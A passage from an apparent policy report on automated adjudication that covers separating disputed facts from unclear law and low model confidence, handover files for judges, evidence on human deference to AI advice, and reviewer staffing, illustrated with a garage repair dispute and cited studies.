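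Besides reaching the recipient, the message should state what the other side alleges, ask about each material fact in plain words, and explain what will happen if they don't reply. But courts can't require contact before every default judgment, or debtors could escape judgment by ignoring their post. After a set number of attempts, the court has to decide on the information it has.

The program should then record the missing answer as unknown, not as "yes". This is a small change to the software, but it prevents a later step from using silence as proof:

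| What the court has | Entry for the disputed fact | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Returned letter or unopened message | Not reached | Try another channel |
| Confirmed delivery, no reply | Unknown | Decide on the claimant's evidence, and allow easy reopening |
| Reply that accepts the fact | Admitted | Treat the fact as settled |
| Reply that denies it | Disputed | Refer it to a fact-finder |

If MiDAS had recorded "unknown" in the file, it could still have issued a repayment request for an overpayment that wage records proved, but it would have had no basis for a fraud penalty. With the same entry, Robodebt would have had no fortnightly income from which to calculate a debt. In the garage case, the court could order the customer to pay the extra 1,200 euros only if the garage produced evidence of the call, such as a statement from the mechanic. That statement might be false, and nobody would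 have tested it if the customer stayed silent, so he needs an easy way to reopen the case.

A court could also estimate how many disputes it still misses. If it interviewed a random 200 of the 700 silent defendants and found that 20 had a good defence, it could estimate that roughly 6–15% of all 700 did, or about 40 to 105 missed disputes. The people hardest to reach may have different reasons for their silence, so the court would have to try much harder to contact the chosen 200 than it does with an ordinary defendant.

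## Whether a factual dispute can be told apart from low confidence and unclear law

When the customer does reply, a program's estimate of what he owes may still be uncertain. The cause may be a disputed fact, unclear law or a weak prediction, and the right referral depends on which it is.

- Disputed fact: the garage says the customer agreed to the extra work by telephone, and he denies it. A fact-finder has to hear both sides.
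- Unclear law: both sides accept that he said "do whatever it needs", but they disagree about whether those words oblige him to pay another 1,200 euros. A judge or lawyer has to answer that, and hearing the mechanic would not help.
- Weak prediction: the invoice is a blurred scan that the program reads badly. A better model or a clean copy may be enough.

A confidence score of 60% could result from a factual dispute, unclear law, or a model's difficulty reading the evidence. If a court treats all three alike, a judge may hold a hearing about a blurred scan, or a larger model may decide which of two witnesses to believe. The second mistake is worse because the larger model will probably return a confident answer and nobody will look at the case again.

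### Confidence and dispute in the garage case

A program can be confident or unsure whether or not the parties disagree:

| | Parties agree on the material facts | Parties dispute a material fact |
|---|---|---|
| Program is confident | The customer accepts that he authorised 600 euros of work. The program can order payment. | The customer denies the call, but the program is 95% confident that he owes the extra 1,200. |
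| Program is unsure | Both sides accept the call, but the invoice is illegible or the law is unclear. | The two statements contradict each other, and the program is 55% confident. |

The danger arises when a program is confident about a disputed fact. Suppose that judges in past cases believed the garage in 95 of every 100 disputes over a telephone call. A program trained on those cases could be 95% confident whenever a garage alleges a call, whatever the customer writes. It would pass a calibration check and clear a 90% threshold, so it would order every customer who truthfully denied the call to pay without a hearing.

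When the program's confidence is low, it could look for the cause by deciding the case again under each party's version of the facts, much as German judges do. Suppose the repair worked and the program is 60% confident that the customer owes 1,800 euros. If it assumes that he agreed on the telephone, it is 97% confident that he owes 1,800, and if it assumes that he didn't, it is 96% confident that he owes 600. The low confidence in the first decision therefore comes from the factual question of whether he agreed.

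If the model's confidence remains at 60% even when it assumes the call took place, either the law is unclear or the model is weak. A stronger model with a good record on similar cases might show which. If several strong models still disagree, unclear law becomes the more likely explanation.

This procedure works only if the program first detects that the parties dispute the call and can then describe the call without deciding the legal question. There is evidence that both steps are difficult.

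### What finished judgments leave out

To measure how often a program is confident about a disputed fact, researchers need cases as they stood before they were decided, but mostly they have judgments. In the Strasbourg studies of selective prediction, for example, the programs received facts that the court had already found. *LAR-ECHR* (2024), a test of legal argument built from the same court's cases, acknowledges that judges publish as "facts" only the information that supports their decision.

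That is probably too sweeping, but even a milder version would spoil the test. High confidence is justified when a program reads only the account the judge accepted.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a judge's wording reveals the result, using 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunal judgments. The programs received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, and predicted whether the claimant had won, lost or neither. In about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims, at least one legally trained reader found language that revealed the outcome.

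Watson and colleagues' best program used 5,000 three-word phrases and scored 62 out of 100 on a measure that averages F1 across the three outcomes. With only the 200 phrases that a language model had marked as giveaways, such as "claimant failed to", it scored 56. Law PhD students who read the same summaries scored about 51. But when the researchers removed the 200 phrases and retrained the program, it still scored almost 62.

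They conclude that researchers can use judgments if they check them for such leaks. This is reasonable for predicting outcomes but not enough for detecting disputes, because deleting "claimant failed to" hides the judge's conclusion without restoring the losing party's account, which the judge may have cut to a sentence or left out. The original claim and response forms would contain that account, but researchers can rarely get them. Feng, Li and Ng (2026), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, criticise the field for concentrating on better scores on standard datasets. That focus gives researchers little reason to look for other material.

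*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested models in conditions closer to those of an undecided case. For 657 Chinese civil cases, models predicted whether the court would grant each claim fully, partly or not at all, using the plaintiff's claims and a list of each side's evidence instead of the court's findings. In one case, a landlord and a restaurant tenant had filed documents that conflicted over when the tenant moved out. The two best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right about 51% of the time when given the evidence and 56% when given the court's findings.

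Working from the evidence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 46% of claims when both sides had filed evidence and 58% when the defendant had filed none. Given the court's own findings, it scored 51% and 64%, so the gap remained even after a judge had resolved the conflict between the two sides' documents. Contested cases may be harder for other reasons, such as courts granting more claims in part. Low accuracy in contested cases therefore doesn't show that a program is reacting to the dispute.

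The order of the evidence also affected the predictions. When both sides had filed evidence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose completely in 2% of cases if the plaintiff's evidence came last and in 18% if the defendant's did. Plaintiffs actually lost completely in 17% of these cases. A similar program might accept the garage's account or the customer's depending on whose statement the clerk uploaded last.

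These are old models, and the evidence lists came from summaries in the judgments, so a court had already decided how to describe each item. Still, a court could use the weakness as an easy check by running each case a second time with the order reversed and referring it to a human if the answer changes.

### One-sided answers on conflicting evidence

*Cherry-pick Override* tests the dangerous combination more directly, because the models receive the evidence on both sides. The material consists of public claims that fact-checkers had examined, not lawsuits. Each model reads a claim with evidence collected by annotators and chooses one of four labels:

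- supported;
- refuted;
- conflicting, when the record contains material support for the claim and material evidence against it;
- insufficient, when the record doesn't establish the claim either way.

Insufficient evidence and conflicting evidence need different remedies. If the evidence is insufficient, the system can look for more. The study argues that more searching can't resolve a conflict, because nothing was missing. That claim is too strong for a court, where a recording of the telephone call would resolve the conflict between two statements. But until somebody finds a recording, a program has no good reason to choose between the statements.

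One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models classified the claim as "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%, although the dataset's label was "conflicting".

The dataset labelled 150 of the claims as conflicting. The panel, which decided by majority vote, picked a side on 18.7% of them. Four newer models, tested one at a time, did so more often:

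| Model | Picked a side on conflicting evidence |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% |

The instructions should have made this rare. They described the "conflicting" label in detail, told the models not to label such a case "refuted", and gave three worked examples, all labelled "conflicting".

The models also answered yes or no on 9–29% of 35 claims with insufficient evidence, so the failure is not specific to conflicting evidence. They seem generally prone to giving a yes or no, even when the instructions allow them to withhold one.

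The panel's average confidence was nearly as high when it wrongly picked a side on conflicting evidence (90%) as when it correctly picked a side on one-sided evidence (93%). No confidence threshold in the study removed the errors without also removing correct answers.

The study tested whether the models had missed the conflict by giving each of them a new question in a separate conversation. The model received the same claim and evidence but not its earlier answer, and had to say whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly picked a side, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively.

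The other two models failed a validity check the study had set in advance, because they reported a conflict in too few of the cases they had themselves labelled conflicting. The finding therefore covers only two models. It shows that both could identify the conflict when asked, but doesn't prove that either took it into account while writing its original answer.

This is a good reason for a referral system to ask the two questions separately. A program that would order the customer to pay might correctly answer "yes" if asked only whether the two statements about the call contradict each other. On these figures, however, a program asked separately would still miss about a third of the conflicts that its original answer missed.

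### Which repairs helped

The study tried several ways to reduce one-sided answers on conflicting evidence:

| Change | One-sided answers on conflicting evidence | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions instead of a bare list of labels, four single models | From 59–64% to 21–48% | Fewer false "conflicting" labels |
| Panel picks a side only if no member answers "conflicting" | From 18.7% to 10.0% | Accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67% |
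| Panel picks a side only at 90% confidence or more | From 18.7% to 10.7% | Accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra lists the evidence on each side before answering | From 29.3% to 18.0% | False "conflicting" labels rose from 9% to 20% |

Detailed instructions helped most and had no obvious drawback, so a court should start with them. The panel results also suggest that a majority should not decide whether there is a dispute. In 13 of the 27 errors with a complete set of votes, one model had not picked a side and the other two outvoted it.

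Listing the evidence first helped three of the four single models, but with GPT-5.6 Terra it would be expensive in a court where most claims are undisputed. If the same rates applied to the earlier example of 200 disputed and 800 undisputed claims, the court would find about 23 more disputes but make 88 more needless referrals. At 200 euros per review, these 111 extra referrals would cost 22,200 euros, or almost 1,000 euros for each extra dispute found. Even after listing the evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of these its own list contained evidence against its answer.

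All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable. When two reviewers independently relabelled 20 of the claims, they agreed on only 10 and never both marked the same claim as a conflict to preserve. The hosting service can also affect the results. The same version of gpt-oss-120b, given the same prompt on two services, answered differently on 22% of claims, so a court would have to repeat its tests if it changed supplier.

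A disputed fact also differs from conflicting evidence. A customer can dispute the call even when every document supports the garage. Conversely, the invoice and the workshop diary may give different dates for a repair, but the date is not disputed if both parties accept the one on the invoice. A detector built for fact-checking would also have to identify what the parties contest.

### Hard and easy questions of law

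Researchers have worked for much longer on detecting unclear law. In *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program*, Gardner (1983) wanted a program to distinguish questions it had enough information to resolve from questions competent lawyers could argue either way. Her Stanford thesis, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, makes this ability the most important requirement for such a program.

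The finished program, which she described in a 1987 book, analysed law exam questions about offer and acceptance, the rules on when an exchange of messages makes a contract. In one of them, a buyer telegraphs that he needs a carload of salt immediately and asks whether the seller will supply it. The program has to consider whether this is an offer or only an enquiry. In outline, it works like this:

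1. It receives the facts in a formal language and takes the events in order.
2. It keeps track of the legal position, such as "no legal relations" or "offer pending". One route between those two positions has nine conditions.
3. It tries to settle each condition with legal rules and common-sense knowledge about what words mean.
4. It compares the result with stored examples, which are typical situations instead of real precedents. If the rules give an answer and no example contradicts it, the question is easy. If the rules give none and the examples don't settle it, or if the examples point the other way, the question is hard.
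5. At a hard question, it follows each possible answer and produces a tree of outcomes.

Such a tree is more useful for a referral than a confidence of 60%. In the garage case, it would show that the open question is whether "do whatever it needs" counts as agreement, and that the customer owes 1,800 euros if it does and 600 if it doesn't. A lawyer could start with that question. But the method depends on the stored examples, so a hard question may look easy if nobody has entered the example that would cast doubt on the answer.

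Gardner's program also did not need to detect disputed facts. It worked on exam questions, which state what happened, so no party denies, for example, having sent a telegram. Every hard question the program found was about how to apply the law to those facts.

The British Nationality Act program described earlier left vague terms to its user. For example, the Act requires applicants for naturalisation to be of good character but does not give complete rules for deciding who is. A program of this kind can only ask the user whether the condition holds and use the answer like any other fact.

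That division of labour is sensible if the user is a lawyer who knows that the question calls for judgement, but in an automated system it can conceal the uncertainty. If an official enters "no" under "good character", the file doesn't show whether the official was unsure what the applicant had done or unsure whether it was bad enough. The entry "work authorised: yes" in the garage's claim has the same defect.

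### "Authorised" and "reasonable"

Lawyers call such points mixed questions of fact and law. To decide whether the customer authorised the extra work, a court has to find out what he said, work out what his words meant in that conversation, and apply the law on agreements. He could deny having authorised it for quite different reasons:

| Customer's explanation | What is open | Who should receive it |
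|---|---|---|
| There was no call. | Whether the call took place | Fact-finder |
| There was a call, but I only said I would think about it. | What he said | Fact-finder |
| I said "do whatever it needs", but we were talking about the brakes. | What they were discussing and what the words meant | Fact-finder, then a judge on any legal question |
| I agreed, but the law requires a written estimate. | Whether the law requires one | Judge or lawyer |

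If the form's only question were "Did you authorise the work?", he would answer "no" in all four situations. The program would detect the disagreement each time but could not determine who should resolve it. The form needs to begin with questions about events and words: whether there was a call, what each person said, and what they had been discussing. Questions about the legal consequences can be separate.

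*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists general clauses such as "reasonableness" among the main difficulties for AI in judging. It treats evidence as a separate problem, because training a model on legal texts does not help it determine whether someone was in a certain place at a certain time. Teaching a model more contract law could therefore make it more confident about what the customer owes without making it better at finding out whether he took the call.

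The word "reasonable" also makes it harder to apply the rule that fact-finders decide facts and judges decide law. Suppose a customer and a garage agree on the parts used and the hours worked, but the customer says 1,200 euros was not a reasonable price. They agree on what happened, yet two sensible people could disagree about whether the price was reasonable. In American negligence trials, juries often decide whether somebody took reasonable care even when nobody disputes what that person did. Who decides a mixed question of fact and law therefore depends on the local legal system as well as on what is uncertain, and somebody has to enter that system's rules into the program.

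Vague words may also explain some of the apparent conflicts in fact-checking data. For *Cherry-pick Override*, one person reread the 20 relabelled claims without their evidence and judged that nine had no definite condition for being true. Four of these used words such as "secure" or "unfair" without giving a standard. Two people could agree on everything that happened and still label such a claim differently.

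### When no listed authority fits

The law can also be uncertain because the program doesn't have the right legal sources. In Demir's October 2026 test on US case law, described earlier, generative models often picked a ruling when the right answer was "none of these".

In one question, a court had declined to introduce a remedy that seemed better only in hindsight. All six generative models chose a ruling from another case on a similar subject, claims and remedies that a party had not pursued in time. Three of the four decision models, which return probabilities as Jev does, correctly chose "none of these".

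Lawyers already make this mistake with real cases. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving false AI output. In 933 of them, somebody had cited a real authority for a point it didn't support. If an automated system confidently chose the wrong ruling, it would hide an open question of law, just as a confident finding about the call would hide a dispute of fact.

A weak model can also make the law look less certain than it is. In the version with missing rulings, accuracy ranged from 50% for GPT-4o-mini to 78% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a better model could correctly answer many of the questions the weaker one got wrong. But Gemini also picked a ruling in 38% of the questions where none was right, so its agreement with another model would not prove that the law was clear.

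The decision models' probability for "none" was more useful. Given one question with the right ruling and one without it, the models would assign the higher "none" probability to the question without it 73–89% of the time, depending on the model. A court could use this probability to decide which legal questions need a lawyer.

However, the test covers only one kind of legal uncertainty. Demir notes that an authority can also be missing because another court has overruled it or because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction. The questions also don't cover points on which two valid rulings conflict, where a lawyer would expect a program to report both.

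### Combining conflict and confidence

A system can use both confidence and conflict because they are different signals. *Cherry-pick Override* tested this on 344 answers in which one of the panel's three models had picked a side. To measure conflict, a separate model call divided each claim into parts and marked whether the evidence supported each part, refuted it, did both, or was insufficient. The study then ranked the answers by how likely they were to involve a claim that the dataset labelled conflicting.

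If reviewers checked the top 20% of each ranking, they would find the following shares of the one-sided answers on conflicting claims:

| Signals used | Share found |
|---|---|
| Which model gave the answer | 22% |
| Model and confidence | 31% |
| Model and conflict | 38% |
| Model, confidence and conflict | 42% |

The conflict signal clearly adds information, but using it in a rule for deciding cases gave mixed results. When the panel picked a side on 28.8% of all claims, 22.0% of its answers were wrong under the combined rule and 20.7% under confidence alone. When it picked a side on 25.6% of claims, the combined rule did better by about four percentage points. The conflict check flagged only 13 of the panel's 28 one-sided answers on claims with conflicting evidence, and it also flagged 21 of 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way.

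A combined detector could still catch two kinds of case that a single signal would miss. Contradictory statements can trigger a referral even if the program is 95% confident that the customer agreed on the telephone. Low confidence can trigger a request for a clean copy when an invoice is illegible but nobody disputes anything. The detector can't find a denial that the customer never sent, or tell from the answer "not authorised" whether he is disputing the facts of the call or the law.

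A court should therefore not average the two signals into one score, because high confidence could then cancel out a clear contradiction. A safer design would check them in order:

1. For each material fact, ask separately whether the parties' accounts are incompatible. If they are, refer the question to a fact-finder, whatever the program's confidence.
2. If they are not, apply the law to the agreed facts. If confidence is low, request missing documents or try a better model.
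3. If strong models still disagree, or no authority fits, refer the legal question to a judge or lawyer.

No study described here has tested this sequence on lawsuits. A proper test would need real claims and replies written before judgment, with lawyers marking each open point as fact, law, mixed or neither. Since two reviewers agreed on only half of 20 fact-checking claims, the court would first have to check how often the lawyers agreed.

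## Whether the person who receives the case finds the facts afresh

Referring the garage's claim to a judge helps the customer only if she decides for herself whether he agreed to the extra work. Lawyers call this deciding *de novo*, or afresh. If she just signs a finished draft in the garage's favour, the customer is no better off, even though the system detected the dispute correctly.

### The handover file

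For each disputed fact, the judge needs to know exactly what is in dispute, what each party says, what evidence supports each version, who bears the burden of proof, and what the customer owes on each possible finding. The garage has to prove the telephone agreement. Assume that the customer has to prove that the repair failed. The handover file would then look like this:

| | The telephone call | The repair |
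|---|---|---|
| Disputed proposition | The customer agreed by telephone to extra work for 1,200 euros | The repair failed |
| Garage's version | He agreed after the mechanic found more to do | It worked |
| Customer's version | He never agreed | It failed |
| Garage's evidence | Mechanic's statement, invoice | Mechanic's statement, workshop diary |
| Customer's evidence | His own statement | His own statement |
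| Evidence nobody has obtained | Telephone records | An expert's inspection of the car |
| Burden of proof | Garage | Customer |
| Result if proved | He owes 1,800, unless the repair failed | He owes nothing |
| Result if not proved | He owes 600, unless the repair failed | He owes 1,800 or 600, depending on the call |

The judge can use the row for missing evidence to order the telephone records before the hearing. The file should also list the facts both parties accept, such as the authorisation of the first 600 euros, and any disputes the system left out as immaterial, such as the delivery date. The judge can then also check whether the system was right to treat those facts as agreed and those disputes as immaterial.

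Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested software that helps officials find facts in Colorado unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official has to question them. One language model reads both accounts and lists points to follow up, including any conflicts between them. The official chooses from the list, and a second model drafts questions that the official can edit.

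Eight officials worked through past claims in which the worker had quit, alternating between weeks with the software and weeks without it. Six reviewers compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones the officials had written with the software, and had no clear preference for either kind. The software saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance, and raised the average number of questions from 3.8 to 4.3. All eight officials still called it useful. Two said it often suggested points they would have missed, and they did write better questionnaires with it. Two people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their results suggest that a list of possible points helps weaker fact-finders most.

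A model can also get the file wrong. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British public services, an interviewee describes a social worker who had an AI assistant summarise an assessment. The summary differed completely from the assessment, and the client might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read it. A judge who reads only the handover file can't catch such an error. This is another reason to link each entry to the parties' own words and let both parties correct the file before the judge receives it.

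### One question or the whole case

The system can refer the whole case or only the disputed question. If it refers only the question about the call, the finding has to get back into the program:

1. The program pauses the case and sends the judge the question and the handover file.
2. The judge hears both sides and records "proved" or "not proved", with reasons.
3. The program replaces the entry "disputed" with this finding and applies the rule again.
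4. The judge checks the resulting order and signs it.
5. The parties receive the order, the finding, the reasons and the calculation together.

The judge must enter the finding as a yes or a no. If the judge entered a probability of 60% and the program averaged the two outcomes, the customer would owe 1,320 euros, which is wrong under either party's version of the facts.

Referring only one question saves the judge's time and leaves the arithmetic to the program. But facts that nobody asked about come up at hearings. Suppose the customer mentions that he paid the mechanic 300 euros in cash. A judge who can answer only the question about the call has nowhere to record this. Splitting the questions between judges is also a problem, because one might believe the mechanic about the call while another finds him unreliable about the repair.

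A court can avoid most of these problems by giving one judge all the disputed facts in a case, the full record, and the power to add a question or take over the whole case. If the court hasn't measured how many disputes its system misses, it should refer the whole case to a judge.

Either party should be able to appeal against the judge's finding, the program's application of the law, and the system's classification of a fact as undisputed. If they couldn't appeal against the classification, nobody could correct the error when both the system and the judge had missed a dispute. A single appeal against the final order would usually be simpler than a separate one against each finding. If the appeal court reverses the finding on the call, the program can recalculate the sum. If the court finds that the program misapplied the law, the agency must also look for every other case with the same error.

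In the UK, people's rights may depend on how much a human was involved in the decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 2025 statute gives people affected by a significant, solely automated decision the right to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, so an agency might try to avoid them by referring one minor question to an official. A separate right of appeal would protect people against this.

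### Whether people follow AI output

People often accept a program's wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly alone. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles to answer 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The experimenters chose which suggestions would be wrong, so that some caseworkers saw suggestions that were right 53% of the time and others saw only correct ones.

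The control group got 49% of the answers right, and caseworkers with the best chatbots got 76%. But on the questions for which some people saw a wrong suggestion, the control group got 38% right, and those who saw the wrong suggestion scored 18 percentage points lower. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy on easy questions by about two thirds, though this comparison included only four easy questions. The caseworkers' opinions of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy.

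Caseworkers also ignored good advice. On hard questions, those with a chatbot that was always correct were right only 65% of the time. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore make them reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and rearrests. They found that people who initially disagreed with an AI more often stuck to their own judgment than deferred to it. When the AI was right and people were initially wrong, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. They kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it was right and the AI's was wrong.

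Studies of real judges also give little sign that they trust automated advice blindly. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who received recommendations based on these scores followed them 70% of the time. The judges might have made many of the same decisions anyway, so this figure doesn't measure the recommendations' influence. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who received no recommendations. Another study in the review found that the scores' influence declined over time.

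These results are reassuring about risk scores, but a draft finding differs from a score because it comes with reasons, and accepting it saves the judge an hour's work. A judge who receives only a score can disregard it, and has to write the decision either way. None of these experiments gave judges a draft finding about a disputed past event and measured how often they corrected it. Until someone does that, a court should assume that some judges will behave like the caseworkers, especially when they have little knowledge of their own to check the draft against.

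### When to show the draft

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In the researchers' simulation using the existing decisions, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

Let h be the probability that each person is right and a the probability that the AI is right. If their errors are independent, the method's accuracy is

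ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h)

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. If h and a are both 80%, the method is right 89.6% of the time and needs a second person in 32% of cases.

The method works much less well for judging credibility. If people are about 54% accurate at detecting lies and machines about 55%, as reported earlier, the method would be right 56% of the time and need a second person in half of all cases. When the AI is wrong, the method also does worse than ordinary advice, by about 12 percentage points in Berger and colleagues' data, because the tie-breaker often makes the same mistake as the AI. A court could use the method to check what a contract or invoice says, but should not use it to decide whether the mechanic is lying.

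A cheaper option is to have one judge decide before seeing the AI's output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) sets out such a procedure for accountants. The screen hides the AI's answer until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or makes people stick to a wrong first answer.

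Some evidence suggests that it matters whether people read an AI summary before or after the source material. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced readers most when they came before the reviews. When the summary came afterwards, readers often didn't revise their opinion. If judges respond similarly, reading an AI draft after the evidence would protect them from its mistakes, but it might also make them less likely to use the draft to correct their own.

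Some judges already work in this order. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported on a survey of 112 US federal judges, in which more than 60% had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work. Judge Rodriguez of Texas, who co-authored the survey, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in a field he knows well, but only after he has decided the case. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel warns judges that using AI before reviewing the record can magnify their confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what they already think.

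Sargeant and colleagues object to withholding a program's prediction from the human reviewer. They compare a system that hides uncertain predictions with one that shows them beside a yellow warning flag. They consider the flag legally safer because hiding a prediction discards information and puts some people through a different process from everyone else. They don't claim that the flag leads to better decisions, and overconfident reviewers may ignore it.

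Their objection has less force if the court withholds the draft in every referred case until the judge has recorded a provisional finding. The judge still gets the information, and everyone whose case she hears gets the same process. If she then changes her finding, the system should keep both versions and her reason for the change. The court would learn how often judges correct a mistake after seeing the draft and how often the draft misleads them.

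### The Social Security Administration

The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, has used software to support human decisions for years. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives an insider account of this. Glaze created the main program, and another author, Ray, helped run the agency's appeals office.

A state office first decides whether an applicant is disabled, and the applicant can ask it to reconsider. If that fails, one of about 1,500 administrative law judges decides the claim afresh. The applicant can appear in person and submit new evidence, and the judge can call medical and vocational experts. The applicant can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council, and some applicants go on to a federal court.

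After the judge gives instructions and a staff member drafts the decision, the main program, Insight, checks the draft for about 30 possible problems. For example, it can compare a cited rule with the claimant's date of birth and detect that the rule is for the wrong age group. Insight doesn't decide any part of the claim or recommend a remedy. The agency's own studies associated Insight with better drafts and faster processing, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited.

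The appeals office also built a model that estimated each claimant's chance of winning benefits. It used the estimates only to move likely winners up the queue, and hid them from the people deciding the claims to avoid prejudicing them. This was wise, because the model marked about 10% of cases as likely awards when only 2.5–3% of cases usually ended in a full award, so most of the marked claimants must have received less than a full award. These errors made other people wait somewhat longer, but they could have changed the outcomes of claims if judges had seen the estimates.

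The agency uses another predictive model to skip hearings, but only for claimants with impairments that usually qualify. If the model is wrong, the agency may pay somebody who isn't entitled, but no claimant loses a hearing that could have overturned a refusal.

Insight could not remove the delays involved in deciding claims afresh. Between 2008 and 2019, most claimants waited more than a year for a decision on their appeal, and nearly 110,000 died before they got a final decision.

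### Training, powers and time

The largest experiment on training judges to use AI, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first got an AI assistant and six 90-minute lessons on using it. The second got the assistant and a general course on law and technology. The third got only the general course.

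Judges who took the specific lessons logged in to the assistant about 56 times each, compared with about 10 times for those who took the general course. They also used it more for improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to spot. In a district where about a fifth of the judges had the assistant and the specific lessons, the courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases, and the rate of appeals did not rise.

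Those results are encouraging for productivity, but they don't show that the judges found facts correctly, because a party may accept a wrong finding when an appeal would cost too much.

Fact-finders need practice catching errors as well as lessons on the tool. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to address the risk of automation bias, or excessive reliance on a system's output. A court could give trainees old files with planted mistakes, such as a summary that omits the customer's denial, and show them what they missed. General experience may not be enough, since experienced caseworkers in the Los Angeles study did only slightly better than newer ones.

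A trained judge still needs the power to act on her doubts. She must be able to question witnesses, require the production of documents, appoint an expert, change any entry in the file and stop the automatic order. The human reviewer in the AI Arbitrator, who may consider only the parties' submissions, lacks several of these powers.

Disagreeing with the program should also take no more work than agreeing with it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide on benefits. A civil society staff member interviewed for the study thought caseworkers might feel pressure to accept its recommendations, because they may be short of time and have to justify any departure in a report that other staff check. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recording reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. Agreeing would then no longer save work, unless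 a program wrote the reasons.

The Colorado trial suggests that officials can write better questionnaires when they have more time. Reviewers compared questionnaires that officials wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had originally sent, and preferred the trial version in 56% of comparisons and the original in 26%. The officials in the trial had no backlog to clear, which Magesh and colleagues consider a possible reason for the difference. They may also have been better than average, or more careful because they knew they were taking part in an experiment.

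### When 8,600 cases need a person

Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases a year and its system decides 14% of them, the share in the more careful of Saka's tests. The other 8,600 go to fact-finders. At two hours each, they need 17,200 hours, or the work of 11 people who each have 1,600 hours a year for cases. If the agency has only nine, they can work 14,400 hours and finish 7,200 cases. It then has three obvious choices:

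| Choice | Cases referred | Time per case | Hours needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 8,600 | 2 hours | 17,200 | The backlog grows by 1,400 cases a year |
| Hurry the reviews | 8,600 | 100 minutes | About 14,300 | Fact-finders make more mistakes |
| Automate more cases | 7,090 | 2 hours | 14,180 | Unreviewed wrong decisions rise from about 50 to 380 |

The last row uses the results of Saka's less careful system, which decided 29.1% of cases. That system would save 3,020 hours and add about 330 wrong decisions, or one for every nine hours saved.

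Hurrying could be even worse. If it raised the fact-finders' error rate from 5% to 10%, they would get 430 more cases wrong. In the 20 minutes cut from each case, a judge might have asked a question like which telephone the mechanic used. Hurrying may still look like the mildest choice, because the cut to each case is small and nobody has to change a published threshold.

Hurried reviews also make automation look better. Under the cost rule for confidence, a review costing 200 euros with a 5% error rate justified a threshold of 85%. A 100-minute review costs about 167 euros, but a 10% error rate adds 200 euros of expected harm, for a total of 367 euros. This lowers the threshold to about 82%, so the system decides more cases alone. An agency that understaffs its reviews can therefore produce figures that justify reviewing fewer cases.

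The agency will feel pressure to act on a backlog because its monthly statistics include the backlog but omit many wrong decisions. Before it knows how many cases will arrive, it should set a maximum error rate for automatic decisions and a minimum time for hearings to help it resist this pressure.

It also needs some spare capacity. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) applies queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to offices that handle American food assistance. In the simplest queueing model, with one fact-finder and irregular arrivals, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is the average working time divided by the share of time the fact-finder is free. If cases need two hours of work on average, they take an average of 20 working hours when she is busy 90% of the time and 100 when she is busy 98% of the time. An agency that matches its staff almost exactly to the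 expected workload will therefore have long delays even if the forecast is right.

Sorting the cases by what is uncertain, as suggested earlier, could save hours with less harm. If half of the 8,600 cases needed only one hour because the parties agreed on everything except one fact, the total would fall to 12,900 hours, which nine fact-finders could handle with some time to spare.

### Who gets referred more often

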